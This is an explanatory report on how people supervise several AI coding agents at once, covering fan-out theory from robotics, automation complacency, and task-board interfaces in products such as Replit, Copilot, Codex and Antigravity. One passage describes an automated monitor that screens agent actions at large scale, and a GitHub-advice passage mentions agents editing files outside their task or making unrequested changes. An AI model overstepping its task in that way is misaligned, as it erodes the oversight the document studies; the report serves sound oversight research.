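# Interfaces for supervising several AI agents at once

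## What a person supervises when several AI agents work at once

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, editing files or operating a browser. During 2025 and 2026, software developers, and later other office workers, began running several agents at a time, leaving them for minutes or hours and coming back to judge the results. A person with one agent mostly reads and replies, but a person with five has to divide up the work, remember what each agent is doing, notice which one needs help and decide which results to trust. Software companies and researchers have built interfaces for this kind of supervision, which differ a good deal in which of these tasks they make easier.

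### One developer, three sessions

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study of developers who run coding agents side by side, gives an example. A developer opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in three windows and gives each copy one ticket: a new feature in the user interface, a bug in the server code, and a set of tests. The agent on the bug stops to ask for clarification, and the developer answers while the other two keep working. When the agent on the feature finishes, the developer reviews the result and then asks for a dark theme.

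Suppose the third agent, whose task is to write tests for an invoice calculation, makes a mistake. It runs the existing code, records the results, and writes tests that expect them. One result is wrong because the code rounds the tax incorrectly, but every test passes. The agent reports that it has finished, and the developer, busy with the dark theme, accepts the work.

Each of these three runs is a session, one agent's work on one task from the instruction to the result. A session leaves a trace, the record of the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and their results. It usually also leaves artifacts, products that a person can inspect separately from the trace, such as a plan, a code change, a test report or a screen recording. In software, the final artifact is usually a pull request, a code change submitted for review before being merged into the project. The faulty test is a silent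 defect, an error in finished work that no failed test, warning or other visible signal reveals.

The sessions required different things from the developer. The question about the bug needed only a short answer, but the agent was idle until it got one. Leaving the finished feature until the evening would only have caused a delay. The tests required somebody to open a file, but nothing on the screen gave any reason to do so.

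### Four jobs

The supervisor's work can be split into four jobs: assigning work, tracking the state of each session, intervening during a run, and judging the result.

Assigning work involves choosing what to hand over, wording the instruction and dividing tasks so that agents do not interfere with each other. GitHub's *How to orchestrate agents using mission control*, a guide to its screen for running several Copilot agents, gives advice on all three. Two agents that edit the same files can produce conflicting changes, so GitHub recommends working in sequence when one task depends on another, when the developer is exploring unfamiliar work, or when a person has to check assumptions between steps. Documentation, log analysis, security reviews and work in separate modules run well in parallel. The guide also contrasts a bare request to fix an authentication bug with one that describes the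 symptom (users get an error after 30 minutes), names the configuration file that should give them an hour, and says where the pull request should go.

Assigning work well also depends on knowing what agents can do, and their abilities vary by task. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, its November 2026 report on its own research staff, that agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching training, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A supervisor who assigns all three kinds of work on the same terms will have much more trouble with some than with others.

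Knowing the state of a session means knowing which task it belongs to and whether the agent is working, stuck, waiting for a person or done. This part of supervision grows most clearly with the number of agents, because each one adds another state to remember. It is also separate from understanding the work, since a developer can know that the test session has finished without knowing anything about the tests.

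Intervening means answering an agent's question, correcting a misunderstanding, or pausing and restarting the agent. GitHub advises intervening when tests keep failing or when the agent changes files outside the task, makes improvements nobody requested, shows in its log that it misread the instruction, or keeps trying an approach that has already failed. A correction is more useful when it names the file the agent must leave alone, explains why, and specifies where the change belongs than when it only says that something looks wrong. GitHub adds that catching a problem five minutes in might save an hour of wasted work, which is plausible, but this is a vendor's advice and isn't backed by measurements.

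Interventions are common on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September predecessor of the November report, found at least one intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the November report estimated a 46% chance of success without help. If a developer started three such tasks and their outcomes were independent, all three would succeed without help about one time in ten. These estimates came from an automated classifier, and other developers' tasks may differ from OpenAI's, but the estimates help explain why developers can rarely start several agents and leave them to finish unaided.

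Judging the result means deciding whether to accept the work. GitHub advises reviewers to read the session log for reasoning errors, then the changed files, then the automatic checks, and to look especially closely at files they did not expect to see in the change. An agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence that the work is acceptable. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, an article on the November report, notes that apparently complete assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. In the invoice tests, the failure was in judging the result. The assignment may have been clear, the screen showed the state accurately, and nothing during the run called for help.

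An interface can improve one of these jobs without improving another. A screen that highlights every waiting agent would have brought the question about the bug to the developer sooner, but it would not have helped with the tests. A better view of code changes might have exposed the wrong number while the agent on the bug still waited unnoticed in another window. Long and colleagues found a similar split when they tested their own supervision tool with 16 developers. Participants completed tickets at a 63% higher rate and reported less effort in keeping track, but they did not report significantly more control or more success in redirecting the agents. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Claims that a design "helps supervision" should specify which job it helps with.

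These jobs also take time from the same person. A developer who spends less time keeping track of agents can use the time saved to review results more closely or to start a fourth session. If the developer starts a fourth session, each result may get no more scrutiny than before, or even less, although the tool has made supervision easier.

### Why one window is enough for one agent

A chat window and a terminal (the text window where programmers type commands) both show a single stream in chronological order. This works well for one agent. The latest line shows the agent's current status, and its questions appear right above the box where the person types a reply. The person can remember the task because there is only one, and can scroll back to see the history.

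When a developer supervises three agents, time order is no longer a useful way to follow their output. The most important line may be twenty minutes old and in a window behind two others. Unless the developer looks at an agent's window, they can't tell whether it is working or waiting for an answer. Long output pushes the original instruction off the top of the screen, so a developer who returns to a session has to work out what it was for. If two agents are editing the same file, neither window shows it. Developers try to keep track with extra monitors, written logs and home-made dashboards, but Long and colleagues heard in interviews that stalled agents still go unnoticed.

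A person cannot supervise several agents by reading everything they write. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is about three quarters of a word), while an average adult reads about 5. Three agents writing at once therefore produce text roughly 19 to 26 times as fast as a person reads. The gap over a whole day is smaller because agents pause, for instance while tests run. But a person who cannot keep up with one agent gains little from seeing the full output of three.

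Chat also suits delegated work poorly because it is designed for exchanges in which each turn refines the one before. People who delegate tend to request most of the work in their opening message. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's usage data, reports that the first turn of a conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is more than twice as likely as the fourth to contain a task that would take a person over an hour. After such a message, the person has nothing to say for a long stretch, even though there is a lot to display.

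### From completing lines to parallel sessions

The earliest of these coding assistants completed code as the programmer typed. The programmer supervised by reading each suggestion, which was one or a few lines long, and either accepting it or continuing to type. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, dates the later stages from the company's own experience. From 2023 to 2025, its staff had chatbots generate short snippets and copied them into an editor by hand, so a person still saw every piece of code. In 2025 and 2026, coding agents began to write and edit whole files. By the time the paper was written, agents ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents.

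OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025 as a command-line tool, and later added desktop applications. Weekly active Codex users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI study on which Vaughan comments. The tasks also grew larger. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, about 70% of individual users had made at least one request that the company estimated would take a person more than an hour.

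Longer runs make parallel work attractive, because starting a second task is worthwhile during a half-hour wait but not during a ten-second one. GitHub says that a step that used to take between 30 seconds and a few minutes becomes a draft that may take up to an hour, and that the gain comes from having several drafts under way. Most individual runs are still short, however. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works on a single turn and found that the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about level. So far, it is mainly the most ambitious users who need to supervise long unattended work.

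### How many agents, and who could follow them

Eight of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed said they usually ran three sessions at once, and most of the 14 ran between two and four. Each developer's maximum was between three and eight, except for one who described giving small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions at once. The researchers recruited the developers within one research organisation for their experience with parallel sessions, so these figures apply to enthusiasts.

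Most users still run one agent at a time. Buteau, in *Agentic AI turns work into delegation*, reports from the Codex study that about 64% of individual users and 67% of users in organisations ran no concurrent sessions. Johnston and colleagues report that just over 10% of users manage three or more agents at some point each week. Particle.news' *OpenAI's Codex grows into a multimillion-user productivity platform*, an aggregator's summary of what OpenAI told the news outlet Axios, gives a much higher figure, with more than 60% of users running several tasks at once during the day. This is hard to reconcile with the Codex study unless the two count different things, and the study is the safer guide because it sets out its populations and measures.

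At OpenAI, by contrast, only 10.7% of employees kept to a single workflow in the week the study examined, and 28.6% ran five or more agents at once. The company sets no limit on its employees' use of AI, which few other employers could afford. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of its research staff ran at least four agents simultaneously and over 10% ran at least 16, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's account of the November report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). When OpenAI introduced this measure in September, it used each person's peak for the day and included subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for itself, so a researcher with 16 agents may have launched three and never dealt directly with the rest.

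The largest numbers of agents come from whole companies. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, which cites the company's September publication *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI announced, also in September, that 10,000 agents had worked together on a single mathematical problem.

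A person can follow the three sessions in the opening example well enough to answer each question, know what each agent is doing, and read each pull request properly before accepting it, but already can't read all three traces in full. With 20 small, separate issues, the person can check the results one after another but can hardly watch the runs. For OpenAI's researchers, it is doubtful that even the results can all be checked. According to the iXBT account, each researcher's agents do 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per day, or about 46 hours, so watching one day's work in real time would take nearly six working days.

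When 30,000 agents run at once, nobody follows them individually. At Anthropic, according to Mint, an automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. Another system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These reviewers supervise a filter and see only what it passes on. A developer with a handful of sessions still chooses what to look at, and a better display can improve that choice. The number of agents one developer can supervise depends largely on how long each agent can work without help and how much of the developer's time it takes when it needs help.

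## How many agents one person can supervise: what theory predicts

Long before coding agents existed, robotics researchers turned these two quantities into a formula for fan-out, the number of robots or drones one operator can run at once. Olsen and Goodrich set out the basic version in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. In a study of drone operators, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added the delays that arise when a machine needs help and the operator is busy or has not noticed.

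### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. Olsen and Goodrich plot a robot's effectiveness against the time since the operator last attended to it. Effectiveness falls over time, and neglect time ends when it drops below the lowest level the operator would accept. Their simplest robot drives in a given compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. More obstacles shorten its neglect time, so any measurement of neglect time applies to a robot on a particular kind of task.

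Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to get a robot working acceptably again. Typing the command is usually a small part of it, because the operator also has to choose which robot to help, work out its situation and decide what it should do. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term interaction effort, because an observer can't tell exactly when an operator starts thinking about a particular robot. Cummings and Mitchell use ordinary time.

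A machine that runs for NT and then needs IT of attention takes up IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's day. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

A coding agent that works for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of a developer's time uses a quarter of the developer's attention, so fan-out is 12/4 + 1 = 4. While the developer deals with one agent, the other three keep working. By the same formula, an OpenAI researcher with 16 agents would need each one to run acceptably for 15 minutes per minute of attention.

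A developer at full fan-out has no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, three agents take 75% of the developer's time and two take 50%, so a comfortable number may be well below four.

### Waiting time

The basic formula works only if the agents need help one after another. In practice two may need it together, or one may stop without the developer noticing. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time (WT), the time a machine spends in need of help before the operator turns to it:

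fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With an average wait of 2 minutes, the example becomes 12/(4 + 2) + 1 = 3. The formula counts a minute of waiting as if the developer had spent it on that agent. This makes sense for a drone, which may be flying off course while it waits. A coding agent that is waiting for an answer usually sits idle, so a patient developer might reasonably run a fourth agent and accept the delays.

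Waiting time itself grows with the number of agents, which is easy to miss because the formula has only one symbol for it. Suppose run lengths and interaction times vary randomly around averages of 12 and 4 minutes, following the exponential distributions common in queueing theory. Suppose also that the developer notices every request immediately. Bad timing alone then produces these waits:

| Agents | Share of time the developer is busy | Average wait | Fan-out calculated with that wait |
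|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 1.0 minutes | 3.4 |
| 3 | 65% | 2.4 minutes | 2.9 |
| 4 | 79% | 4.2 minutes | 2.5 |

A person supervising two agents has room for more, but with four, the delays reduce the person's capacity below four. At three agents, the capacity given by the formula roughly matches the actual number. Long and colleagues also found that three sessions were typical among the developers they interviewed, but the match is coincidental because the 12 and 4 minutes are invented.

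Problems that the operator doesn't notice can delay drones much longer than waiting in a queue does. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, supervise four simulated drones in two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds because the operator was free but hadn't noticed a problem, such as a drone circling a target that the operator had forgotten to attack. These unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, with the time operators needed to solve each problem counted as waiting. In the harder sessions, adding the waits to the formula lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on which decision aid the operator had.

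One of those aids marked busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and their queues were as long as those of people who had only a table of text. The smallest loss of capacity, 36%, came with an aid that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each aid, which is too few to rank the designs, but the result suggests that a display meant to help can distract operators from machines that need attention.

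The percentages also come from people who always had four drones, so they are weak evidence about waits with two or ten. Cummings and Mitchell describe their formula as an upper limit on what an operator could manage, not a forecast of what a given person will manage.

### Longer runs do not help if review grows with them

Fan-out depends on the ratio of neglect time to the attention each run needs, so it won't necessarily rise as agents improve and can work longer on their own. If an agent's runs grow from 12 minutes to an hour and the attention each run needs grows from 4 minutes to 20, fan-out is still four, and the developer reviews fewer, larger pieces of work.

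Some of the attention a session needs is fixed, such as the minute it takes to remember what the task was. Interaction time can be written as a + b × NT, where a is the fixed part and b is the review time that each minute of unattended work creates. If a is one minute and b is 0.25, a 12-minute run gives a fan-out of 4, a one-hour run gives 4.75, and a four-hour run gives 4.93. Fan-out never passes 1 + 1/b, which is 5 here, however long the runs are. Longer runs help only by spreading the fixed part over more work, so raising the limit requires a lower b.

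Whether b stays constant is an empirical question. A reviewer can judge some large changes quickly, for example when an agent renames a function in 200 files and the edits all look alike. Other changes take longer per line as they grow, because the reviewer has to check how the parts affect each other.

Longer runs can also move work to the start of a session. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic and then operates alone for a long time. Writing the instructions could take so much effort that the operator ends up worse off. A developer has a similar problem if they spend half an hour writing a specification so that an agent can run for an hour.

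Fan-out also does not measure output. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A slower coding agent would likewise let one developer supervise more sessions without getting more work done.

### How much a supervisor can read

Long and colleagues cite a gap between agents' output speed and human reading speed, which gives a rough idea of how large b would be if people read everything. The agent speeds come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers' daily use of Claude Code and Codex. The median speed was 33.9 tokens a second for Codex and 46.8 for Claude, and both varied widely.

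The reading speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), an analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, and most read between 175 and 300. Long and colleagues used a rule of thumb from OpenAI to convert the average to about 5.3 tokens a second. By the same rule, the agents' medians are roughly 1,500 and 2,100 words a minute. Brysbaert cites a review that found that people can't read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

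Neither figure in the comparison fits code review very well. Brysbaert's participants read prose, which is easier than code, and they did not have to look for mistakes. The token counts include internal reasoning, which made up about two fifths of Codex's output and which the developer may never see. Long and colleagues also compare lines of code, with 140 to 200 written per minute and 20 to 40 read, but the source is a personal blog.

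Agents also pause to run tools, so totals for a whole request are more useful than speeds. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the average request took 4.3 minutes, and dividing their totals gives about 4,600 tokens produced per request. Reading them all would take about 14.5 minutes. If the developer read everything and did nothing else, b would be about 3.4 and fan-out would be 1.3.

At a fan-out of four, the developer would have 86 seconds for each of these requests, enough to read about a tenth of the output, or perhaps a sixth if the hidden reasoning is left out. Parallel supervision at this pace therefore depends on leaving most of the record unread, so it matters how the developer or the interface picks the part to read.

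### Why people watch reliable automation badly

More reliable agents ought to make that choice less important, since fewer of the unread parts contain errors. But they may also make the supervisor worse at finding the errors that remain, a problem Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the argument that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and knowledge of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

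For a developer, this could happen in two ways. A developer who no longer writes invoice code gets less practice at spotting rounding errors, and one who did not follow the session lacks the context to see why a number is suspicious. Developers used to get both the practice and the context by doing the work themselves.

Complacency is a separate problem, in which people check less because the automation has usually been right. Suppose one result in fifty contains a serious error and a developer carefully reviews ten results a day. In a five-day week, the developer will find one error on average, and some weeks none. The developer may easily conclude that the reviews are a waste of time, especially when another agent is waiting.

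Human-factors researchers describe what the supervisor loses as situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. A status display mainly helps with the first. In the invoice example, the developer perceived that the tests had passed, but did not understand that the agent had copied the expected values from the existing code, or anticipate that the tests would fail if someone later corrected the tax rounding.

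Cummings and Mitchell note that situation awareness can fall when workload is high, because tasks compete for attention, and when it is low, because of boredom and complacency. Adding agents could therefore harm it, and so could making them more reliable. Their experiment offers little support for the claim about complacency. They expected people with the most automatic aid to overlook more problems than those who used the timeline displays, because they had less to do. They found no such pattern, and in the harder sessions this group left problems unnoticed for significantly less time than the users of the scheduling aid. But half an hour is a short time to become complacent, and the groups were tiny, so the experiment is inconclusive.

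The evidence for AI agents is also indirect. Much of the research cited in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper concerns other uses of AI, such as essay writing. But they do report one closely related finding, that experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. A supervisor who did the same would let the invoice error through. It is harder to say whether this habit comes from complacency, time pressure or a sensible judgement about where errors usually are.

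### Where the comparison with drones breaks down

In the drone simulation, the researchers knew when each problem began. A drone's performance visibly became unacceptable when it entered a threat area, so they counted waiting time from that moment. The agent in the invoice example went wrong when it wrote the wrong number into a test, but nothing signaled the error. If nobody ever finds it, the session appears to have needed no help, and the formula can give a fan-out of four. If a customer finds it a week later, the agent has in effect waited a week, and the formula gives a fan-out of barely more than one.

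Olsen and Goodrich had already seen a version of this difficulty. Their robot can be heading towards its target at full speed while driving into a dead end, so it scores highly on current progress just as it goes wrong. Measuring an agent's progress by the tests it passes or the steps it completes has the same weakness. Neglect time can be measured only to the extent that someone can tell whether work is acceptable while it is under way.

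Published lengths of agent runs can't substitute for neglect time (NT), because they measure how long an agent stayed active. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses activity time, the time a robot can act before it needs a new command, instead of neglect time. An agent that stays active for 45 minutes may have gone wrong in the third minute. Using 45 minutes as NT in the formula would then overestimate how many such agents a person can supervise.

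Neglect time also mixes what a machine can do with what its supervisor believes it can do. Olsen and Goodrich observed that operators who distrusted a robot intervened sooner, which shortened its measured neglect time. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which Goodrich co-authored, separates the two by using one term for how long a robot can operate by itself and another for how long the human thinks it can. In the study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, as the researchers had predicted, and the new model estimated it better. Actual fan-out fell further below its upper limit as the gap between the human's estimate and the robot's ability grew.

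This refinement seems especially relevant to AI agents, whose abilities vary so much between tasks that a supervisor will often misjudge them. A developer who underestimates an agent interrupts work that was going well, while one who overestimates it returns to find that it stopped or went astray long ago. But the study still required knowing how long the robot could operate alone, which isn't known for agents that fail silently.

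Interaction time also transfers poorly to code review. Cummings and Mitchell could stop timing an interaction when the operator sent the drone a new instruction. The interactions varied a good deal, averaging 82 seconds with a standard deviation of 58, but each had a clear end. Code review has no comparable end, because a developer can stop after glancing at the summary or go on to read the changed lines, run the program or recalculate the invoice by hand. Interaction time therefore depends partly on how many errors the developer chooses to risk, and people with other agents waiting may choose differently from people supervising only one.

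Several simplifications were already questionable for robots. Cummings and Mitchell assume the machines are alike and independent, but coding agents may do quite different tasks or edit the same files. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that the usual measure ignores false alarms, which take up the operator's time even though the robot needs no help. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, adds that older models only allow for one person dealing with one machine at a time. A developer may give three agents the same correction in one message, which would make fan-out higher than the formula suggests.

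### What the formula predicts for interface design

Despite these weaknesses, the formula can help predict how much different interfaces could achieve. In the example with 12 minutes of neglect time, 4 of interaction and 2 of waiting, fan-out is three. A display that made every waiting agent obvious could raise it to four at most, and only if it also removed queues, because the agents would still need the same amount of attention. Halving interaction time without changing the waits would also give four, while halving it and eliminating the waits would give seven. Status displays should therefore help most when requests go unnoticed for a long time, and their benefit should level off once people respond promptly.

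Constant interruptions could lengthen the developer's interaction time, so a display that uses them to shorten waits could lose part of the gain. Olsen and Goodrich expected the effort of understanding each robot's situation to grow with the number of robots, and thought this effort was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

The theory is much less useful for predicting whether supervisors catch errors. Interaction time can fall because a good summary helps the reviewer find an incorrect number quickly, or because the reviewer stops looking, and the formula gives the same increase in fan-out in either case. A developer who spends ten seconds accepting each 12-minute run, with no waits, has a fan-out of 73 regardless of how many errors they miss.

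## Task boards: showing the state of every agent

A task board has one card per task and groups them by state, such as running, waiting for a person or ready for review, so a developer can find the agent that needs help without opening every window. This can help developers avoid the delays seen in Cummings and Mitchell's drone study, where unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting.

### States and moves

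A card's position is useful only if it matches the state of the work, and that depends on the rules for moving cards. Seven states cover most delegated tasks: draft, queued, running, waiting for a person, ready for review, applied (merged into the project's main version) and failed. The table gives a sensible rule for each move, though shipped products follow only some of these rules.

| Move | What triggers it | Evidence it should require |
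|---|---|---|
| Draft to queued | A person | A written task, with a way to tell whether it succeeded |
| Queued to running | The software | Prerequisites are in place and the agent has its own copy of the files |
| Running to waiting | The agent, or a rule that an action needs permission | One specific question or action |
| Waiting to running | A person | An answer or decision, saved in the trace |
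| Running to failed | An automatic check, or a person who stops the agent | The last error and a list of the files changed so far |
| Running to ready for review | The agent asks, and automatic checks confirm | Check results for the exact version the reviewer will see |
| Ready for review to running | A person | A comment on what to change |
| Ready for review to applied | A person | A record of who accepted which version |
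| Failed to queued | A person, or an automatic retry | A reason to expect a different result |

Most of these moves start with an event that software can detect, such as an agent asking a question. A stall produces no such event, so the card for an agent whose download has hung stays under "running" unless the software also watches for inactivity. A simple timer will raise false alarms, because an agent waiting for a long test run is also inactive. It may be better to show on each card the time since the agent's last action and let the developer judge whether it is stuck.

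The results of checks can also go out of date. If the tests pass at 2:10 and the agent edits a file at 2:15, the pass applies to the version before the edit.

Vendors have to decide whether the user or the software triggers even minor moves, and they sometimes change their minds. OpenAI's Codex app, for example, has changed how it handles local sessions that were active in the past 24 hours and interrupted by a crash. According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of OpenAI's announcements, an update of October 31, 2026 let the user choose whether to resume these sessions or keep them paused. A version released on November 10 resumes them automatically. This saves a click for a user with ten sessions, but it also restarts any agent the user would have preferred to leave stopped.

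### What four products show

Replit, a service for building applications in a web browser, has the most literal board of the four. *How the task board works* describes four columns. Drafts holds planned tasks, each with a title, a description and a step-by-step plan. When the user accepts a task, its card moves to Active and the agent starts building. Finished work moves to Ready, where the user can apply it to the main version or dismiss it. Done holds applied tasks, cancelled tasks and archived planning sessions, so its card count can exceed the number of applied tasks. Replit has no column for failed tasks or for agents waiting for an answer.

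GitHub introduced its screen for supervising Copilot agents under the name "mission control". Its current documentation describes an agents panel that opens from any page on the site and an Agents tab in each repository (where a project's code is stored). Both show sessions in a list, without columns. Each session has a status, and clicking the session opens its log. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the opened session also shows its length and how many tokens it has used. The user can send a correction, which the agent acts on after its current tool call, or stop the session without losing code the agent has already uploaded. GitHub's *About agent management* says that users can also run Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex from the same place, but they can't send corrections to these third-party agents mid-run.

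The Codex app groups sessions, which OpenAI calls threads, by project. OpenAI's *Codex app features* describes a sidebar that shows the open thread's plan, sources, generated files and summary, and a separate pane for code changes. The rows in the task list show less. The *Codex changelog* lists a badge, added in February 2026, that shows whether a task's pull request is a draft, open, merged or closed. In November, OpenAI gave the terminal version an "agent command center" that marks results the user hasn't read.

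Google's Antigravity began as a code editor with a separate Agent Manager. In *Agent Manager*, Google promoted the tool as a place to "oversee dozens of agents simultaneously" across several workspaces. The manager became a standalone application in Antigravity 2.0. Google's tutorial *Getting Started with Google Antigravity* shows conversations grouped by project, with plans, code changes and screenshots in a side pane. The Pragmatic Engineer's software industry newsletter, *The Pulse*, describes this layout as a copy of the Codex and Claude desktop apps.

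| Product | Main grouping | What the list and the opened task show | Main actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | State | Title and state; then plan, work log, test output and preview | Start, rename, cancel, review, apply |
| GitHub agents panel | The user's sessions | Status; then log, token use and length | Correct, stop, archive, share, open the pull request |
| Codex app | Project | Pull request badge; then plan, sources, files and summary | Approve an action, comment on changes, create a pull request |
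| Antigravity 2.0 | Project | Conversation name; then plan, code changes and screenshots | Rename, comment, approve a plan |

Grouping by project suits a developer who wants to continue yesterday's work. It is less helpful for finding out which of ten agents needs an answer, because the waiting ones may be scattered across several projects. *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes digging through project folders in Antigravity to find paused agents, and asks for one list of every conversation waiting for feedback. Another post, *Would really appreciate some integration of Antigravity IDE and Antigravity*, complains that since the two programs were separated, users can no longer see which conversations have finished and need to be revisited. Two forum posts can't show how common the problem is.

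State marks can make up for much of this without a board. CNOE's *Live Status, Input Required & Unviewed Message Indicators on Sidebar Conversations*, a design document from an open-source project, explains that users couldn't tell from the sidebar which conversations were active or had new responses. Its designers added separate marks for agents that are working, agents that need input and responses the user hasn't opened, all visible even when the sidebar is collapsed. Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, describes having coloured circles added to thread titles in Codex: green for a pull request awaiting his decision, yellow for a question and red for a stuck agent. He dropped them after moving to the Claude app, which already shows each thread's state.

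The vendors' pages are good evidence of how the products work, but they don't show that the products help. Unlike Long and colleagues, who tested their own dashboard, the vendors don't report in these pages how many stalled agents or faulty results their users notice.

### Separate working copies

If two agents edit the same folder, one can overwrite the other's changes or run its tests on code that the other has half rewritten. Developers usually avoid this by giving each agent its own copy of the folder. Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, can open one project in several folders called worktrees, each with its own branch, or line of changes. Each agent can then edit and test files in its own worktree without changing the files in another agent's.

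Replit makes an isolated copy for every task. The Codex app lets the user run a thread in the project folder itself, in a new worktree or on a remote machine. The Copilot desktop app has the same three options, according to GitHub. In both apps, two agents that run directly in the project folder are not isolated from each other.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* says that with worktrees, several agents can work on the same repository "without conflicts". This is true while they are working, but conflicts can still appear when the developer combines the results. Git flags conflicts where two agents changed the same lines, but it misses others. Suppose one agent renames the function that calculates tax, while another adds a call to the old name in a different file. The tests pass in both worktrees, Git combines the changes without a warning, and the program breaks. The tests therefore need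 to run again on the combined version.

Replit's agent automatically resolves conflicts when a user applies several tasks. This spares the user tedious work, but the combined code may differ from anything the user reviewed. Replit advises users to ask the agent to fix whatever doesn't look right, but by then the changes are already in the main version.

Worktrees separate only files, so two agents that use the same test database can still spoil each other's results unless each runs in a remote environment with its own database. The extra folders also take up disk space. OpenAI's app lets users set how many worktrees to keep before it deletes older ones, and the session manager in GitHub's app has a column showing how much space working files occupy.

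### Dependencies and limits

Some tasks can't start until another task has produced something they need. In Replit's example, a dashboard depends on a database schema, which defines the tables where the application stores its data. The dashboard task stays "queued" until the schema task finishes. In GitHub's guide to mission control, the developer decides the order of tasks.

"Finishes" could mean either that the schema agent has reported that it is done or that a person has applied the schema. If the dashboard agent starts as soon as the schema agent reports, a mistake in the schema spreads into the dashboard before anyone has looked at it. If it waits until a person has applied the schema, the mistake is more likely to be caught first, but both tasks are held up while the developer is away. Replit uses "finished" both for tasks that are ready for review and for tasks in the Done column,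 so it's unclear from its documentation which rule applies. Waiting for a person seems better suited to a schema, which much else depends on, than to a piece of help text.

Replit also queues tasks when a user reaches their subscription plan's limit on active background tasks. Queued tasks appear in the Active column, so only two agents may be working when the column shows six cards. Each card should also show why its task is waiting, since a developer can often unblock a dependent task by reviewing its prerequisite, but a task held up by the limit must wait for a free slot unless the developer pays for a larger plan.

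A limit on running agents does not limit unreviewed work. Suppose a developer's agents finish six tasks an hour and the developer can carefully review only four. After four hours, eight finished tasks are waiting, however few agents run at once. The oldest also become harder to judge, because the main version has changed since their agents copied it. A limit that counted both running and unreviewed tasks would match the agents' pace to the developer's by stopping new work until the developer caught up. It would also leave paid-for agents idle, which may be why Replit's limit counts only active tasks.

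### Five tasks as a list and as a board

The developer with the invoice application now has five tasks. One agent is building the dark theme. Another, assigned to a login bug, is stuck on a download it started 26 minutes ago. A third has finished the invoice tests. A fourth has finished a feature for exporting invoices, but three of the project's 41 existing tests now fail. The last task, an export button, needs the export feature before it can start.

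A bare list in a terminal might look like this:

```
1  dark-theme       running   12 min
2  login-bug        running   41 min
3  invoice-tests    done      18 min
4  invoice-export   done      25 min
```

The stalled agent looks like one that is making progress, and the export with failing tests looks like a success. The export button is missing from the list because it has no session yet, so the developer has to remember it. Real terminal lists can be a little better. For example, the session list GitHub (2026) added to its command-line tool in August lets users open, close and switch between sessions with single keys, which makes checking each one quicker.

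A board that follows the rules in the first table would show more:

| Queued | Running | Needs a person | Ready for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export button: waiting for invoice export | Dark theme: last action 20 seconds ago | Login bug: no action for 26 minutes | Invoice tests: 41 existing and 9 new tests pass |
| | | Invoice export: agent finished, 3 of 41 tests fail | |

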